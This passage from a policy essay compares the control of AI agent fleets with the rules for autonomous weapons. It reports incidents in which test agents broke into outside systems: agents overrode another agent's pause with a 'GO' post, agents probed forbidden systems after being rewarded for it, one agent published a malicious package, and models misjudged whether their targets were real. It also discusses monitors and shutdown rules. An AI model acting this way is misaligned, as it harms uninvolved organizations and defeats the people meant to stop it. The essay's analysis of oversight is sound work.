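But agents change much more often than most weapons. If the company's supplier updates the model every month and the company changes an instruction or a tool twice a week, that makes about 116 changes a year. Three approvers who each spent two hours on every change would spend about 700 hours a year between them, and they would probably soon start signing without reading. Automatic tests should handle most changes, and the approvers should see only those that give the agents more access, let them do something irreversible, or replace the model.

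A fixed review schedule isn't enough either. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed, under EU rules, to reconsider the safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must also revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration raises the risk. The second duty matters more because serious incidents can develop well before a six-month review might fall due. Only 60 days passed between the first note on the agents' message board and the break-in at Hugging Face.

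An agent's behavior can change without anyone deciding to change it. OpenAI found that during one training run, its agents increasingly probed systems that were off limits, partly because some of them had earned rewards that way. The engineers had not intended this, so a rule that relied on them to report changes would have missed it. Developers need to measure how often their models break the rules during training, and treat a rise as a substantial change even if the design is the same. A company that only rents a model can't see its training, but it can count how often its agents hit their limits each week.

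### Stopping to ask

When they reach their limits, agents should be able to stop or ask for input more easily than weapons can, because most agents have a working connection and a task like processing an invoice can wait until morning. But OpenAI's agents rarely gave up on a task, even when it seemed impossible. The company is now training its models to recognize broken tasks and either ask for clarification or stop.

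An agent's request for permission should go to a named person through a channel that other agents can't use to answer. During the attack, one agent paused because it reasoned that it shouldn't do unauthorized harm to real systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization and carried on. Some agents refused to take part, but that didn't stop the others. When hundreds of agents are working on the same thing, the attack goes ahead even if many of them behave well.

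Agents may also fail to notice that they have reached a limit. The three Claude models in Anthropic's incidents behaved differently when signs appeared that their targets were real:

- Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognized in all four of its runs that the system was real, and kept going.
- Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation.
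- An internal test model, the newest, stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but by then it had already broken in.

Anthropic sees hints of improvement here but warns against drawing conclusions from three cases. Weapons can fail in a similar way, since a munition with a faulty position reading could leave its permitted area without triggering the rule that should stop it. For both agents and weapons, an outside check on the system's location would be more reliable than the system's own reading.

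OpenAI added a check of this kind to its long-running model. A separate monitor reads the whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI wanted the monitor to catch harm that builds up over several steps that are each acceptable. This is a reasonable compromise between having the user approve every step and having them approve none. But the user also wants the work finished, and the evidence on permission prompts suggests that many users will resume without checking if the monitor interrupts them often.

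OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations and reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behavior. It rated everything they missed as low severity. One miss was a command to shut down every process the agent had permission to stop, which had no effect only because it timed out. That may be minor on a researcher's machine, but it would not be minor if the agent ran a hospital's appointment system. A company shouldn't rely on a developer's severity ratings without asking what the agent would be connected to in its own offices.

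### Monitoring, and the decision to switch off

The munition can't receive a command after launch, whereas people can halt software agents in the middle of a task. In OpenAI's case, they had several chances to do so:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | After a security alert, on-call staff advised that stopping the test run was not required |
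| July 5 | Staff found that someone had taken over the shared service, and took it offline |
| July 7 | Hacking tests resumed |
| July 19 | A new alert led staff to begin stopping the tests, six days after the attack on Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI largely agrees, and says some early signals should have triggered a response sooner. Stopping the run on June 27 would not have been enough, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from later runs. The tests would have had to stay off until someone understood what had happened. But the leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know about the message board or grasp its importance, although another team had seen signs of it in May.

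OpenAI says it is now defining who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It is also building tools that can halt tests across the company by type of agent or task. For the most severe alerts, on-call staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule is stricter than the directive, which doesn't require a commander to stop using a weapon while testers re-examine it.

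Even in half an hour of investigation, the company's 200 agents would take 4,000 more actions, at 40 an hour each. It would be better to pause the fleet before investigating. If there were one false alarm a week and each stopped the fleet for half an hour, the company would lose 100 of its 33,600 weekly agent-hours, or about 0.3 percent. A false alarm would do more harm if the agents ran something continuous, such as a power grid, where a sudden stop could itself cause damage.

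Switching off the agents doesn't undo what they have done. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude published a malicious software package to a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. The registry's security software removed it automatically, long before Anthropic knew it was there.

Neither company was monitoring these tests closely enough. Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April, but it found them only in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure led it to search its records. It stopped all its hacking tests the day it first saw suspicious transcripts, but by then about three months had passed since the earliest incidents. OpenAI already had software that checked its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not used it on these tests.

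OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That may be right, but the company improved those monitors using what it had learned from the incident, so the claim is only modest evidence that they would catch a different kind of attack.

### Who answers for the fleet

OpenAI's August post ends by saying that companies must keep AI systems under "meaningful human control", the phrase that critics of the Pentagon's approach use. But the post does not propose that people approve every action. Most of its measures are limits, training, monitors and rules about who can stop a run, which are closer to the directive's approach than to human control over each use of force.

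For autonomous weapons, these measures come before a commander decides on a particular use and answers for it. A fleet likewise needs an owner who chooses the agents' tasks and limits, can shut them down, and answers for their use. The owner's responsibility has to cover what the agents do to each other's work, because they may organize themselves. METR found that one agent in the July incident had sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed on parts of the work. No person ordered those tasks, but the people who launched the agents with that access can still answer for launching them, much as a commander answers for sending a munition into an area without choosing the vehicle it hits.

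Contracts can make it unclear who the owner is. Anthropic and Irregular were both involved in the misconfigured tests, and neither knew the machines were online. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That is a good rule for any company that uses someone else's agents or test environment, because each side then checks the connection instead of assuming the other has.

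Most owners will know much less about their systems than the directive expects of commanders and operators. The person in charge of an agent fleet may be an accounts manager whose only training was a 20-minute video. Companies can fix part of this with drills, such as having the manager halt the fleet and timing how long it takes.

The law of war lets a commander weigh civilian harm against military advantage, but businesses have no comparable permission. A company that expects its agents to break into a stranger's server once a year can't excuse the break-ins by pointing to the money the agents save. Civilian owners should therefore accept much less risk to outsiders than the directive would allow in a weapon, even though most of the harm their agents can do is less serious than a death.

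### The people outside

People who had no role in running the agents suffered most of the harm in these incidents. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test. Claude entered three organizations, and the two that Anthropic had reached by the time of its post had not noticed. Outsiders can't approve an action they know nothing about, and they have no say in the fleet's limits.

They also depend on the developer to find out what happened. METR's investigators and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and saw more than a thousand transcripts. But OpenAI set the scope, which excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes, and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. It also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often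 unreliable. Even so, METR stands by its conclusions, and it published findings that were embarrassing for OpenAI.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR now wants outside researchers to examine the causes of such incidents too, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months. The British inquiry into the Tornado shot down by an American Patriot battery is a military precedent for giving the injured side a role. Hugging Face and the organizations that Claude entered could reasonably ask for a similar role.

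An ordinary company can take the simpler step of making its agents easy to trace. If each agent's emails and web requests carried the company's name and a phone number that someone answers, a stranger who noticed odd behavior could call to have the agent stopped. This wouldn't help against agents that hide what they are doing, but it would help in the more common case of an agent that has misunderstood its task.

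### Both kinds of control in Pentagon software

The Pentagon uses both per-action approval and limits set in advance when AI writes its software. An instruction that took effect on September 8 requires a person to review and approve every AI-generated change to security-critical or safety-critical functions (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*).

Most of the other rules apply before or after that decision. Parts of the department that use AI capabilities must make sure the capabilities meet performance benchmarks before deployment and keep monitoring them in use. Development teams must record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to write or test the software. All AI-written code counts as "unverified input" and must go through the same kind of review and security testing as code that people write. Developers remain fully accountable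 for it. MeriTalk adds that, for proprietary software, teams may use only AI services the department has authorized, and these must let designated authorities audit their use.

If the instruction covers a munition's targeting software, a person would have to approve an AI-written change to the code that picks targets, but nobody would have to approve the targets. The difference makes some sense, because a code change can usually wait a day for a reviewer and an error in it would affect every later launch, while a munition without a radio link can't receive a person's approval after launch.

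The rule depends on somebody recognizing which changes are critical. A change to a routine that converts times between formats can be critical even if it looks harmless. If the munition uses that routine to work out when its 30 minutes are over, a mistake could keep it searching long after the commander expected it to stop. Developers should therefore trace what each piece of code affects before deciding that a change can go in without a person's approval.
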